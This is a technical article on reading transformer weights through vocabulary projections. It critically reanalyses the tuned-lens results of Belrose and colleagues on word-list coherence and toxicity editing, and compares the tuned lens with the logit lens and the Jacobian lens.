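Singular vectors have no fixed sign either, since negating both u_i and v_i leaves the matrix unchanged. Each direction therefore has two lists, one from the top of the ranking and one from the bottom. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) treats the two ends as separate features and explains each using texts that activate it instead of the vocabulary.

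The 2022 researchers also tested some directions by deleting them from the weights. Removing a "fire" direction from a head in layer 22 lowered the probability of "fire" on a suitable prompt much more than removing other directions. Removing the "ice" direction from the same head raised the probability of "fire". These results support the lists for that head, which is very close to the output. Deleting one direction rarely changed the model's overall behaviour.

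### Current uses of vocabulary projection

The method is still widely used. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of practical interpretability, describes it as a standard tool that needs no extra training and whose main limitation is that it assumes a shared vector space. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) applies the singular-vector version to attention heads in GPT-2 and Pythia 6.9B to study how models choose between a memorized fact and a statement in the prompt. The Pythia heads of most interest are in layers 17 to 21 of 32, well before the output.

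Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, used the token-pair tables for a systematic search. They argue that taking the highest-scoring pairs, as Dar and colleagues did, has two faults: tokens with long embedding vectors get high scores whatever the head does, and a few tokens can fill the whole list. They instead choose the tokens whose embeddings the head enlarges most, then look at the top pairs for those tokens. In GPT-2 XL, the two methods' sets of pairs had an average overlap of only 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. The choice of pairs can therefore completely change the description of a head, even when the readout stays the same.

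They also score heads on 20 known relations, such as country to capital. A head's score is the share of known pairs, such as France and Paris, for which the second token ranks near the top of the first token's row. In Llama 3.1 8B, the scores for most relations correlated with the heads' outputs on simple prompts, with coefficients of 0.71 to 0.95. The researchers also read these outputs through the unembedding, so the correlation shows that the weights predict the outputs, but not that the unembedding translates either correctly.

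Elhelo and Geva's ablation results are stronger. When they switched off the heads with the highest country-to-capital scores, accuracy on questions about capitals fell from 0.97 to 0.00. Switching off random heads left it at 0.95, and accuracy on control tasks did not fall. In this case, the word pairs had identified heads that the model needs. The search found relation heads mostly in the middle and upper layers. In a separate procedure, GPT-4o examined each head's top pairs and produced descriptions for 62% of the heads in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B, and for 60 to 96% of those in the middle and upper layers.

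Vocabulary projections are also used to label the features of sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's internal vectors from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. Each direction is a feature, and there are far too many for people to label, so another model usually describes each feature from the texts that activate it most. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) compared these descriptions with ones that GPT-4o mini wrote from the 50 highest and 50 lowest tokens in the feature's vocabulary projection.

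They tested how well each description matched the feature's effect on what the model writes. They had the model write texts with the feature amplified, did the same for two random features, and asked a judge model which of the three sets of texts fitted the description. For features of the residual stream in Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google, the judge chose correctly 56.5% of the time with projection-based descriptions and 49.2% with those based on activating texts, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Descriptions from activating texts were better at predicting which inputs would activate a feature. Combining the two kinds of description worked best.

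Projection-based descriptions did worse on this test in early layers and improved with depth. For early layers, this result is more informative than the annotators' judgements because the test does not depend on whether a list looks coherent. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also point out that the method can't describe features with no natural expression in words, such as a token's position. Still, the lists could help find inputs that ordinary searches had missed. Prompts built from the projections and a related method activated 62% of the residual stream features that had never activated on the reference texts, but only 9.1% of such features from MLPs.

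*A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that a few tokens can also score highly for many different features, so they reveal little about any one of them. One remedy is to choose words informative about the particular feature instead of those with the highest raw scores. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) adds a projection that needs no vocabulary. It multiplies a feature's write direction by the query and key matrices of the next layer's attention heads to see how those heads would use it. This makes no assumption about distant layers because it compares a vector written in one layer with the weights that read it in the next.

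*From Weights to Concepts* adapts the singular-vector method to CLIP's image encoder, which has no output vocabulary. It applies CLIP's final projection matrix to each singular vector, then compares the result with the text embeddings of phrases from ConceptNet, a database of everyday concepts. According to the paper, a simple top-k list describes only part of a vector. For example, the list for a "red apple" direction might include "apple" or "red" but miss the combination. The paper's algorithm therefore builds a weighted set of phrases, choosing each new phrase to account for what the previous ones left unexplained while staying close to them in meaning.

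This allows coherence and accuracy to be measured separately. GPT-5-mini rated how well the phrases belonged together, while cosine similarity measured how closely their weighted sum reproduced the singular vector. Top-k lists were highly coherent but reproduced the vectors poorly, even with 50 phrases. On a test in which birds appear against misleading backgrounds, removing the directions that the new descriptions linked to backgrounds raised accuracy on the worst-affected group from 47.9% to 70.6%, whereas removing the same number of random directions lowered it to 45.1%. The study covers only the last four of CLIP's 24 layers, where applying the final projection to a weight vector skips the least computation.

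## What happened when the tuned lens was applied to weights?

In their paper's appendix, Belrose and colleagues reasoned that because the tuned lens gives a "less biased" view of intermediate hidden states, methods that interpret the weights writing to those states should work at least as well with it. They scored the coherence of word lists and used the lists to make models less toxic. They concluded that the tuned lens "appears to never decrease performance" on word lists, and that for editing it did better than the logit lens on one model and equally well on the others.

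The results support a weaker conclusion. Real weights gave more coherent lists than shuffled weights under both lenses, but the tuned lens also made the lists from shuffled weights much more coherent. Once we correct for this, the tuned lens has no consistent advantage. The editing result comes from one small model.

### The changed formula

Belrose and colleagues summarise the earlier projection methods in one formula:

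T(W) = top-k( f_i(W) W_U ).

W is a weight matrix, and f_i is a rule for extracting a vector with the same dimension as a hidden state. For example, f_i could take the ith row of an MLP's output matrix or the ith singular vector of an attention matrix. With the tuned lens, the word list T(W) becomes

T(W) = top-k( L_ℓ(f_i(W)) W_U ),

where L_ℓ is the translator for layer ℓ. Both versions leave out the softmax, which never changes the order of the tokens. They also leave out the normalisation, which Belrose and colleagues justify by assuming that either the weight vector has mean zero or the unembedding matrix is centred.

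The formula implies that L_ℓ is the whole translator, including the constant b_ℓ. Belrose and colleagues don't say whether they kept the constant when they applied the lens to weights, but they usually included it for hidden states. An older version of the lens code on the model-sharing site Hugging Face includes the constant by default, and a released lens for GPT-NeoX-20B, also hosted there, has it switched on in its configuration.

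The test covered eight kinds of vector from Pythia 125M. Only three are write directions: the right singular vectors of the attention heads' value-output matrices, and the singular vectors and rows of the MLP output matrices. The other five are read directions: the left singular vectors of the value-output matrices, the left and right singular vectors of the query-key matrices, and the singular vectors and columns of the MLP input matrices. The test was therefore broader than the hypothesis, which concerned weights that write to the residual stream.

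It is less clear that the tuned lens is the right correction for read directions. In *William S's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, William S suggested using the tuned lens's maps to correct two kinds of weight analysis: vocabulary projection and direct comparison of neurons in different layers. But William S also noted that the tuned lens learns only the transformation needed to predict the output token, proposed training a similar map to recover the input token from each layer, and argued that researchers would need both. This limitation matters most for read directions, because they respond to what earlier layers have written.

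### Scoring a word list

Asking people whether a word list has a theme is slow, and they often disagree. Earlier studies had used GPT-3 or Google's Perspective API, a service that rates the toxicity of text, but Belrose and colleagues found these too slow for quick experiments. They instead measured how similar the words in a list were to one another, using BPEmb, a published set of embeddings for words and pieces of words. If E(t) is the BPEmb vector for token t, scaled to length one, the score of a list is

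I = (1/k²) Σ_i Σ_j E(t_i)·E(t_j),

where i and j both run from 1 to k. Each product is a cosine similarity, so a list of closely related words gets a high score.

As printed, the formula includes the similarity of each token with itself, which is always 1. Suppose the three pairs in a list of three tokens have similarities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. Their average is 0.4, but the formula adds three self-similarities of 1 and counts each pair twice, which gives (3 + 2.4)/9 = 0.6. For a list of k tokens, the self-similarities contribute 1/k to the score, whatever the tokens are, which is 0.1 for a list of 10 tokens and about 0.03 for a list of 30.

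Belrose and colleagues don't give the value of k for this test, but the scores give a rough idea of it. Shuffled weights score about 0.069 under the logit lens. With fewer than 15 tokens, the self-similarities alone would contribute more than that, and different tokens would need to have negative similarity on average. The lists therefore probably had at least 15 tokens, unless the code left out the self-similarities. The difference between two scores is easier to interpret than the scores themselves, because subtraction cancels the 1/k that self-similarities contribute to each.

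According to Belrose and colleagues, the score usually agreed with human judgement, and agreed more closely with BPEmb embeddings than with fastText embeddings. They give no figures for the agreement. The score was rarely high for a meaningless list, but it sometimes missed lists of words with the same grammatical role, or lists whose theme is clear only from the whole list. For example, a list of prepositions might get a low score even though a person would recognise it immediately.

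The score is also calculated separately for each list. A readout that returned the same ten country names for every vector would therefore score well, even though its lists would reveal nothing about the individual vectors. To provide a baseline, Belrose and colleagues randomly shuffled the entries of each weight matrix, separately for each attention head, and applied the same procedure. Shuffling keeps the numbers in the matrix but removes the structure learned in training. The readout that always returned countries would score equally well on real and shuffled weights.

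### The published scores

The table below gives the mean scores that Belrose and colleagues published for Pythia 125M. The gaps (real minus shuffled) and ratios (real divided by shuffled) are calculated from those scores and do not appear in the paper.

| Weight vectors | Logit lens: real / shuffled | Logit lens: gap | Tuned lens: real / shuffled | Tuned lens: gap | Ratio: logit / tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
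| Value-output, left singular (read) | 0.0745 / 0.0698 | 0.0047 | 0.1240 / 0.1164 | 0.0076 | 1.067 / 1.065 |
| Value-output, right singular (write) | 0.1164 / 0.0695 | 0.0469 | 0.1667 / 0.1157 | 0.0510 | 1.675 / 1.441 |
| Query-key, left singular (read) | 0.0745 / 0.0697 | 0.0048 | 0.1240 / 0.1177 | 0.0063 | 1.069 / 1.054 |
| Query-key, right singular (read) | 0.1164 / 0.0688 | 0.0476 | 0.1667 / 0.1165 | 0.0502 | 1.692 / 1.431 |
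| MLP input, singular (read) | 0.0745 / 0.0689 | 0.0056 | 0.1193 / 0.1163 | 0.0030 | 1.081 / 1.026 |
| MLP input, columns (read) | 0.0864 / 0.0689 | 0.0175 | 0.1564 / 0.1262 | 0.0302 | 1.254 / 1.239 |
| MLP output, singular (write) | 0.0728 / 0.0691 | 0.0037 | 0.1196 / 0.1163 | 0.0033 | 1.054 / 1.028 |
| MLP output, rows (write) | 0.0796 / 0.0688 | 0.0108 | 0.1630 / 0.1532 | 0.0098 | 1.157 / 1.064 |

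Real weights scored higher than shuffled weights in every row under both lenses. This is the table's best evidence for the hypothesis, because the gap would have disappeared under the tuned lens if the translators had turned the weights' word lists into noise. However, the gap under the tuned lens was only about 0.003 for the singular vectors of the two MLP matrices.

The tuned lens gives real weights much higher scores than the logit lens does, but most of the increase also appears with shuffled weights. For the right singular vectors of the value-output matrices, switching to the tuned lens raised the real score by 0.0503 and the shuffled score by 0.0462. For the rows of the MLP output matrices, it raised the shuffled score slightly more than the real one. In seven of the eight comparisons, shuffled weights scored higher under the tuned lens than real weights did under the logit lens. Belrose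 and colleagues warn that a comparison without the shuffled baseline would greatly exaggerate the improvement.

A readout that finds related words in shuffled weights must be adding some of the similarity. One possible source is the constant b, which pushes every list towards the same tokens. The shuffled scores give some evidence that Belrose and colleagues kept b. Under the logit lens, all eight shuffled scores lie between 0.0688 and 0.0698. Under the tuned lens, the shuffled scores for singular vectors are all close to 0.116, but those for the MLP input columns and MLP output rows are 0.1262 and 0.1532. Singular vectors always have length one, whereas rows and columns can have any length. A vector's length doesn't affect the order of the tokens under the logit lens or under a translator with only a matrix, but it does once the translator adds a constant, because the constant dominates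 when the vector is short. This evidence isn't conclusive, since shuffled rows and columns may also differ from singular vectors in other ways.

### Is the gap consistently larger?

The difference between real and random scores is larger with the tuned lens in five rows of Belrose and colleagues' table and smaller in three, although they write that it is "consistently higher". It falls from 0.0056 to 0.0030 for the singular vectors of the MLP input matrices, and only slightly for the singular vectors and rows of the MLP output matrices.

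The exceptions include two of the three kinds of write direction. One is the rows of the MLP output matrices, the value vectors that Geva and colleagues interpreted as stored predictions. The tuned lens did best on the columns of the MLP input matrices, where the gap rose from 0.0175 to 0.0302. These columns are read directions, which the original hypothesis did not cover, and a map towards the output is harder to justify for them.

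The table also appears to contain an error. Under each lens, the real scores for the query-key matrices are identical to those for the value-output matrices, for both left and right singular vectors. The two kinds of matrices are built from different weights, so four matches to four decimal places are unlikely to be a coincidence. Someone may have copied the wrong numbers into the table, or the code may have analysed the same matrices twice.

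If one pair of rows is a copy, it is more likely to be the query-key pair. In the value-output matrices, the right singular vectors write to the residual stream and the left ones read from it, which is a reason for the right ones to score higher. Both sides of a query-key matrix read from the stream, so there is no similar reason to expect a large difference between them. If we count the duplicated results once, the tuned lens has the larger gap in three comparisons and the smaller in three. The MLP input columns then account for about four fifths of its net advantage.

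The duplicated scores also give a rough idea of how much the baseline varies. For left singular vectors, the tuned lens's gap is larger than the logit lens's by 0.0029 in the value-output row and by 0.0015 in the query-key row. The two rows have the same real scores, so only the shuffled scores can explain this difference. About half of the apparent advantage depends on which shuffled matrix is used. The differences between the lenses for the MLP output matrices are even smaller, at 0.0004 for the singular vectors and 0.0010 for the rows. Belrose and colleagues don't report how much the scores vary between vectors or between shuffles, so it is hard to tell which of these differences are real.

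The ratio of real to shuffled scores is less favourable to the tuned lens. It is smaller than the logit lens's ratio in all eight rows, although the difference in the first row is too small to be certain after rounding. For the MLP output rows, real weights scored 16% higher than shuffled ones under the logit lens and 6% higher under the tuned lens. The real and shuffled scores both include each token's similarity with itself, which adds the same amount to each. Removing it would make all the ratios larger, but the tuned lens would still have the smaller ratio in every row for any list of 15 tokens or more.

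Neither the gap nor the ratio is clearly the right measure. A gap of 0.01 counts the same whether the baseline is 0.07 or 0.15. A ratio makes sense only if a score of zero has a special meaning, which it doesn't for word similarities. A better measure would compare the gap with how widely the scores of shuffled vectors vary. If the tuned lens raised all the scores and also spread them out more, the same gap would be weaker evidence that a particular list came from real structure.

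One conclusion that does hold under both lenses is which weights are most readable. If we rank the kinds of vector by their gaps and leave out the suspect query-key results, the top three for both lenses are, in order, the right singular vectors of the value-output matrices, the MLP input columns and the MLP output rows. Below these, the gaps are too small to rank reliably. Ranking by the real scores alone would have put the MLP output rows above the MLP input columns under the tuned lens, because the output rows' shuffled score rose so much.

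### Averages and the few readable vectors

Under the logit lens, the right singular vectors of the value-output matrices scored 0.1164 on average, compared with 0.0695 for shuffled matrices. Belrose and colleagues plotted the scores and found that this difference came largely from a minority of vectors, which formed a long tail of high scores. Most of the singular vectors were no more interpretable than shuffled ones. They report that the scores for other kinds of weights seem to be distributed similarly.

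This makes changes in the mean difficult to interpret. A larger gap under the tuned lens could mean that more vectors had become readable, or that already readable vectors had slightly more coherent lists. It could also hide losses, if some vectors left the tail while others joined it. Researchers usually study the vectors in the tail, so it would be more useful to know how many of them stay there when the lens changes and whether their words stay the same, but neither can be determined from the published scores.

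The scores are also averaged over all the layers of the model. The tuned lens should make more difference in early layers than in layers close to the output, because there is more of the network left to correct for. If it improved the lists in early layers and worsened those in later layers, the average could stay the same.

These results are less encouraging than those two researchers got in 2022 by projecting GPT-2's singular vectors. The difference may come partly from the models and partly from including the early layers in the average, since the 2022 researchers also found little there. The scoring methods differ too, and if the BPEmb score misses many themes, it could also miss real differences between the lenses.

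The detailed results cover only one small model. Belrose and colleagues say that in preliminary experiments on larger models, the improvement was much smaller and both lenses appeared to perform poorly. They don't give scores for these models.

### Editing a model to be less toxic

The editing test used the word lists to predict the effects of changing the model. It was based on a toxicity experiment in which Geva and colleagues collected the top 30 tokens for each value vector in GPT-2 medium, scored the lists for toxicity with the Perspective API, and chose from the vectors whose lists scored below 0.1. They then set the chosen vectors' coefficients to 3, which is higher than average, to give those vectors more influence on the generated text.

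Belrose and colleagues found that the vast majority of value vectors with low toxicity scores were neutral rather than opposed to toxicity. The vectors' lists contained words such as "the" and "and", and there is no obvious reason why promoting these words would make text more polite. A model that writes only "the" would get a very low toxicity score, so experiments of this kind also measure perplexity to check that the edited model still predicts ordinary text well.

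They therefore set the coefficients of the 5, 10 or 20 value vectors with the most toxic word lists to zero, which stops those vectors from adding anything to the residual stream. They chose the vectors with the logit lens in one set of edits and the tuned lens in the other. The proportion of OPT-125M's continuations labelled as toxic was as follows.

| Vectors switched off | Chosen with the logit lens | Chosen with the tuned lens |
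|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| 20 | 0.43 | 0.39 |

Switching off five vectors chosen with the tuned lens reduced toxicity as much as switching off ten chosen with the logit lens. Switching off 20 vectors chosen with either lens raised perplexity from 27.66 to 27.73, so the edits did almost no damage to the model's predictions. Belrose and colleagues also measured severe toxicity, sexually explicit text, threats, profanity and attacks on people's identity, none of which they had used to choose the vectors. Switching off the vectors chosen with the tuned lens gave the lower figure in 13 of the 15 comparisons on these measures.

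This evidence is more convincing than the coherence scores because it depends on what the vectors do to the model's text. The tuned lens seems to have been better at finding vectors that contribute to toxic text. But the difference between the lenses is only 0.02 to 0.04, and Belrose and colleagues don't report error margins or the number of prompts. With 1,000 independent prompts for each edit, the standard error of the difference at 20 vectors would be about 0.02, so a difference of 0.04 could plausibly be chance. With 10,000 prompts, chance would be a much less likely explanation. The tuned lens did better at all three sizes of edit, but these results aren't independent, since the 20 most toxic vectors include the top five and the top ten.

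The method stayed effective here, but its results probably changed. If the logit lens and the tuned lens had chosen the same value vectors in OPT-125M, the edited models would have been identical. Their perplexities differ slightly after the edits with 5 and 10 vectors, which suggests that the lenses ranked different vectors as the most toxic.

OPT-125M is also an unusual model for testing preservation. The logit lens fails visibly on its hidden states, so an improved readout could help more there than in GPT-2.

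### When neither lens works

Belrose and colleagues repeated the editing experiment on Pythia 125M, Pythia 350M, GPT-2 medium and GPT-Neo 125M. No model's toxicity fell by more than 2%, the researchers' threshold for a significant decrease. In the appendix's summary, they describe the two lenses as performing "equivalently" on these models. This is accurate, but it is very weak evidence that the tuned lens preserves the method's effectiveness, because these edits were not effective with either lens.

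We can't tell from the lenses' equivalent performance whether the tuned lens preserved the useful information. If it had scrambled the word lists completely, the researchers would in effect have been switching off vectors at random. This probably wouldn't have reduced toxicity either, so the lenses would still have performed equivalently. The edit can test preservation only if it first works with the logit lens, which it did only for OPT-125M. The same problem affects the word lists from larger models, where both lenses appeared to perform poorly.

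The type of edit may explain some of the failures. Setting a value vector's coefficient to zero has little effect on texts where it was already close to zero, and a vector may be active only on certain texts. Setting the coefficient to 3, as Geva and colleagues did, makes the vector active on every text. Their edit reduced toxicity in GPT-2 medium, whereas switching off the most toxic vectors in the same model did not. That failure therefore doesn't show that the model's word lists were wrong. Other vectors may promote the same toxic words, in which case removing 20 would make little difference.

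The logit lens works poorly on the GPT-Neo family, and the tuned lens gives much better readouts of its hidden states. Yet editing GPT-Neo 125M still failed with the tuned lens, so either something besides poor word lists prevented the edit from working, or the tuned lens's improvement on hidden states did not carry over to the weights.

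## Is a map trained on hidden states the right map for weights?

A map trained on hidden states is only partly right for weights. FAR and EleutherAI's *Tuned Lens*, the documentation for the lens software, justifies the translator by saying that representations may be "rotated, shifted, or stretched from layer to layer". A readout of a hidden state should correct for all three changes, but a readout of a weight vector should ignore the shift and treat a stretch in opposite ways depending on whether the vector writes to the residual stream or reads from it. The translator also learns associations between hidden states and outputs that are unrelated to these changes of coordinates. These associations help it predict the output, but they can make a weight vector appear to promote words that it does not.

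### The constant

A write direction is a change to a hidden state. If a component adds v to h, the translated state goes from Ah + b to A(h + v) + b, and the difference is

[A(h + v) + b] − [Ah + b] = Av.

The constant b cancels, so the word list for v should come from Av alone. But the formula Belrose and colleagues give for weights applies the whole translator to v, which produces Av + b.

To see what b contributes, suppose we fit the translator by minimizing squared error to the final hidden state instead of KL divergence to the output distribution. Then b = z̄ − Ah̄, where h̄ is the average hidden state at the layer and z̄ is the average final state. The translated weight vector is Av + b = z̄ + A(v − h̄). This treats v as a complete hidden state that lacks everything hidden states at that layer usually contain.

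The term b adds the same scores for every weight vector, and these can easily outweigh a short vector's own scores. Suppose b adds 2 to the score of "the" and 1.5 to "and", while Av adds 0.6 to "Paris", 0.5 to "London" and nothing to the other two. A hidden state that contains ten times v scores 6 for "Paris", 5 for "London" and 2 for "the", which is a sensible readout. For v alone, the ranking is "the", "and", "Paris", "London". The top two tokens are the same for −v, which has the opposite effect on the model, and for any other vector with similarly small scores.

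A shared pull of this kind may have raised the shuffled weights' scores under the tuned lens. The settings of the released lenses don't show whether the weight experiments used b, because separate code for those experiments could have dropped it. Only a rerun with b set to zero would show how much of the increase b caused.

Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens's matrix does almost nothing in the early layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5. A tuned lens without b would therefore give almost the same word lists for weights in those layers as the logit lens, and including b would only pull those lists towards certain tokens. If other models behave the same way, the tuned lens adds nothing useful for reading weights in the layers where the logit lens most needs correcting.

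A readout can contain a constant even without a translator, because some models add one in their final normalisation. The forum post *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* measured the token scores that this constant produces in GPT-2 and found a correlation of 0.656 with the logarithm of token frequency. Such a constant would push a weight vector's list towards common tokens. Belrose and colleagues' formula for weights leaves out the final normalisation, so its only constant is the translator's b.

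### Read directions need a different map

A read direction k matters only through the dot product k·h, so a correct translation of k has to leave that number unchanged when Ah replaces h. Ignoring b and assuming that A has an inverse,

k·h = kᵀA⁻¹(Ah) = (A⁻ᵀk)·(Ah),

where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse of A. Write directions therefore transform by A, and read directions by A⁻ᵀ.

When A is a pure rotation, its inverse equals its transpose, so A⁻ᵀ and A are the same matrix. They differ when A is a stretch. Suppose A multiplies the first coordinate by 4 and leaves the second alone, the unembedding columns for "France" and "seven" are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a neuron has the read direction k = (1, 1). The dot product of k with the hidden state (3, 2) is 5. Translation turns the hidden state into (12, 2).

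| Treatment of k | Translated k | Dot product with (12, 2) | Score for "France" | Score for "seven" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply by A | (4, 1) | 50 | 4 | 1 |
| Multiply by A⁻ᵀ | (0.25, 1) | 5 | 0.25 | 1 |

Multiplying by A ranks "France" first, while multiplying by A⁻ᵀ ranks "seven" first. If we want to know what the neuron responds to, "seven" is the right answer. One unit of "France" in the final coordinates corresponds to only a quarter of a unit at this layer, so the neuron barely reacts to it.

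The affected weights are the MLP input vectors, the query and key matrices, and the side of each value-output matrix that reads from the residual stream. Belrose and colleagues' formula applies the same translator to these weights as to write directions.

Decomposing a weight matrix into singular vectors and then translating them also generally gives different directions from translating the matrix first. For example, a query-key matrix M gives the attention score h_iᵀMh_j for positions i and j. To keep that score the same after translation, M has to become A⁻ᵀMA⁻¹. Unless A is a rotation, possibly with a uniform rescaling, the singular vectors of this new matrix are generally not translated versions of the old ones, because uneven stretching doesn't keep perpendicular vectors perpendicular. The same goes for the value-output and MLP matrices.

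Multiplying a read direction k by A has a reasonable defence. If u is a token's column in the unembedding, the token's score is u·(Ak), which equals (Aᵀu)·k. The vector Aᵀu is the direction that the tuned lens compares with the hidden state when it scores that token. A high score therefore means that the neuron and the lens respond to similar directions in the hidden state, which may be why the MLP input columns did so well in the published test. But the score doesn't measure how strongly the neuron responds when another component writes the token's direction to the stream.

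Using A⁻ᵀ isn't a safe fix either. The training objective doesn't require A to keep information that is useless for predicting the next token. If A shrinks some direction to a hundredth of its size, A⁻ᵀ multiplies it by a hundred, and a small error in the fitted matrix can then dominate the word list. Weight decay should limit this problem by keeping A close to the identity, but a researcher would need to check how much A shrinks the directions it compresses most before inverting it.

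Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, avoids the inverse by using a different vocabulary for each end of a computation. For a given text, Golden converts the whole network into one matrix per input token, then compares the rows with the input embeddings and puts the columns through the unembedding. With Llama 3.2 3B and the text "The bridge out of Marin is the", the largest rows gave words from the prompt, such as "bridge" and "Marin", and the largest columns gave possible next words, such as "most" and "first". Using different vocabularies makes sense because the rows describe what the computation reads and the columns describe what it writes. Golden can use the input embeddings directly because the matrices start at the input. A read direction in a middle layer would also need a map back to the input, which is why a forum proposal for correcting weight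 analyses called for maps trained to recover the input token as well as predict the output.

### Weights in different layers

The same proposal suggested using translators to compare neurons in different layers. Suppose a neuron in layer 5 writes v and one in layer 15 reads k. Researchers sometimes take the dot product k·v as a "virtual weight" between the two neurons, as if a wire connected them. If the coordinates change in between, we should first bring v into the coordinates of layer 15. Translating it to the final layer and back again gives

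k·(A₁₅⁻¹A₅v) = (A₁₅⁻ᵀk)·(A₅v).

Here too, the read direction transforms by the inverse transpose of its layer's A. Multiplying each vector by its own layer's A would give a different number with no clear meaning.

The virtual weight may not need correcting, though. The residual stream carries v forward by addition, so k·v is the exact contribution of the direct path, apart from normalisation. The corrected product estimates the total effect of v by layer 15, including how the layers in between respond to it. For example, if the stream turns 90 degrees between the two neurons, with v = (1, 0) and k = (0, 1), the direct contribution is 0 and the total is 1. The uncorrected product is better for testing whether two neurons are directly connected, and the corrected one for testing whether the first influences the second by any route.

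A map fitted directly from layer 5 to layer 15 would estimate the total without any inverse. Din, Karidi and colleagues proposed linear shortcuts past a transformer's layers in *Jump to Conclusions* (2023). Belrose and colleagues describe that method as relatively similar to their own. If S is a linear map from the hidden states of one layer to those of a later one, the corrected virtual weight is k·(Sv). But fitting S by regression on hidden states creates another problem, which the translator shares.

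### Predicting the output without affecting it

Suppose a hidden state contains two independent quantities with mean zero, x and y, and the final logit of some token is

z = x + c.

A later layer brings in the quantity c from another token's position. Given y, c averages 0.8y, whatever x is. For instance, y might indicate that the current word is French, while c is evidence of French that an attention head moves over from the previous word. Neighbouring words are usually in the same language, so y predicts c, but the model computes c without using y.

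Now fit the best linear prediction of z from x and y, using squared error in place of KL divergence. Because x and y are independent, each weight is the covariance of that quantity with z, divided by its own variance:

weight on x = E[x(x + c)] / E[x²] = 1,

weight on y = E[y(x + c)] / E[y²] = E[0.8y²] / E[y²] = 0.8.

The fitted map is x + 0.8y. If a component raises y by 1, the readout rises by 0.8, but the model's logit doesn't change. This is fine for prediction, because y carries information about the output. It becomes a problem when a researcher puts that component's weights through the map, gets a list of French words and concludes that the component promotes them as the next token.

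We can state the problem more generally. If the final state is z = Bh + c, where B is the effect of the hidden state and c is everything that comes from elsewhere, the least-squares matrix is

A = B + Cov(c, h) Cov(h)⁻¹.

B is the right map for a weight vector. The second term appears only because c and h vary together, and a translator provides no way to separate the two terms.

In other cases the translator is right and the logit lens is wrong. Suppose the hidden state also contains u, which is independent of x, y and c and lies in a direction that the unembedding ignores for this token. A later layer reads u and writes the same amount in the token's output direction, so that z = x + u + c. The translator correctly gives u a weight of 1, while the logit lens gives it a weight of 0 because it uses only u's current direction.

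| Quantity in the hidden state | Effect on the final logit | Logit lens | Fitted translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| x, already in the output direction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| u, which a later layer moves there | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| y, which only predicts what another token will add | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |

The translator therefore corrects an omission but introduces an error that the logit lens doesn't make here. Its weights on u and y look similar, so a word list that appears only under the tuned lens could come from either kind of quantity. To tell them apart, a researcher has to change the quantity and check whether the output changes.

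Belrose and colleagues erased directions from the model's hidden states and found none that strongly affected the tuned lens but not the model. This seems to rule out quantities like y, but they erased each direction at every token position at once. In the French example, that would also erase the record at the previous word, which is where c comes from. The output would change and y would appear to matter, even though erasing it at the current word alone would do nothing. Their other test, of stimulus-response alignment, changed one position at a time, so it should be more sensitive to this kind of error. But it replaced ten directions together and averaged the results, so a spurious direction could still go unnoticed among several real ones.

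### Replacing correlations with derivatives

Gurnee and colleagues designed the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to measure effects instead. The Jacobian of the final hidden state with respect to an earlier one is the matrix of partial derivatives that says how much each entry of the final state moves when each entry of the earlier state moves slightly. The J-lens uses its average:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t],

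lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓh_ℓ)).

Here W_U has one row per token, so it multiplies from the left. The average runs over texts, source positions t, and positions t′ from t onwards, so it includes effects on later tokens as well as the next one. Gurnee and colleagues used a thousand sequences of 128 tokens and computed the derivatives by backpropagation, so they didn't need to train a lens. In Claude Sonnet 4.5 they stopped at the penultimate layer because including the last one sometimes added noise to the readouts. Setting J_ℓ to the identity gives the logit lens.

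The formula has no added constant, which suits weights better than hidden states. A derivative describes the effect of a change, such as adding v to the stream, so J_ℓv estimates the result directly. For a whole hidden state, the same kind of product can be a poor estimate. Golden multiplied a model's ordinary Jacobian by its input embeddings and found that the product was far from the output. A modified Jacobian, which holds the attention patterns, gates and normalisation factors fixed, reproduced the output with a relative error below 10⁻¹³. But it is exact only for the text on which Golden computed it, so it can't supply one fixed map for a weight vector.

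In the French example, changing y at the current word doesn't change c, so the derivative of that position's logit is 0 with respect to y and 1 with respect to u. A J-lens restricted to effects on the current position, which Gurnee and colleagues also consider, would therefore remove the spurious association and keep the real correction. The standard J-lens can still give y some weight, because the attention head will carry the record of French to the next word and affect the logits there. A researcher could mistake this real effect on the next word's logits for an effect on the current prediction.

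*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) relates the J-lens to the best linear readout using a result of the kind proved by the statistician Charles Stein. If h follows a Gaussian distribution and the output f is a smooth function of h alone, the average derivative of f equals the slope of the best linear fit. For example, with f(h) = h³ and a standard Gaussian h, both are 3. If h takes only the values 1 and −1, then h³ equals h at both points, so the fitted slope is 1 while the average derivative is still 3. The paper describes how the two maps differ when the model is nonlinear and the data aren't Gaussian. In the French example, the fitted slope for y and the derivative at the current position would differ even if every quantity were Gaussian, because the output depends on another token and so isn't a function of h alone.

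An average derivative can also hide effects. If writing v raises "bank" by 1 in texts about rivers and lowers it by 1 in texts about finance, the average is zero, and v will appear unrelated to "bank". The derivative will also miss the effect of neurons that switch on only when the change is large. *J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article, therefore notes that establishing a direction's causal role in a particular prompt still requires intervention.

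Normalisation causes a subtler problem. *REVEAL* (2026) points out in an appendix on the J-lens that the derivative of normalisation depends on the context, so averaging the derivatives of the final hidden state is not the same as averaging those of the logits. Suppose v leads to 1 unit of "France" in one text and 2 units of "seven" in another, and that normalisation divides the first by 1 and the second by 4. On average, the hidden state changes by 0.5 for "France" and 1 for "seven", but the logits change by 0.5 and 0.25, which reverses the order. Leaving normalisation out, as Dar and colleagues do, may be adequate for a single text, but the varying scale affects any map that averages over many.

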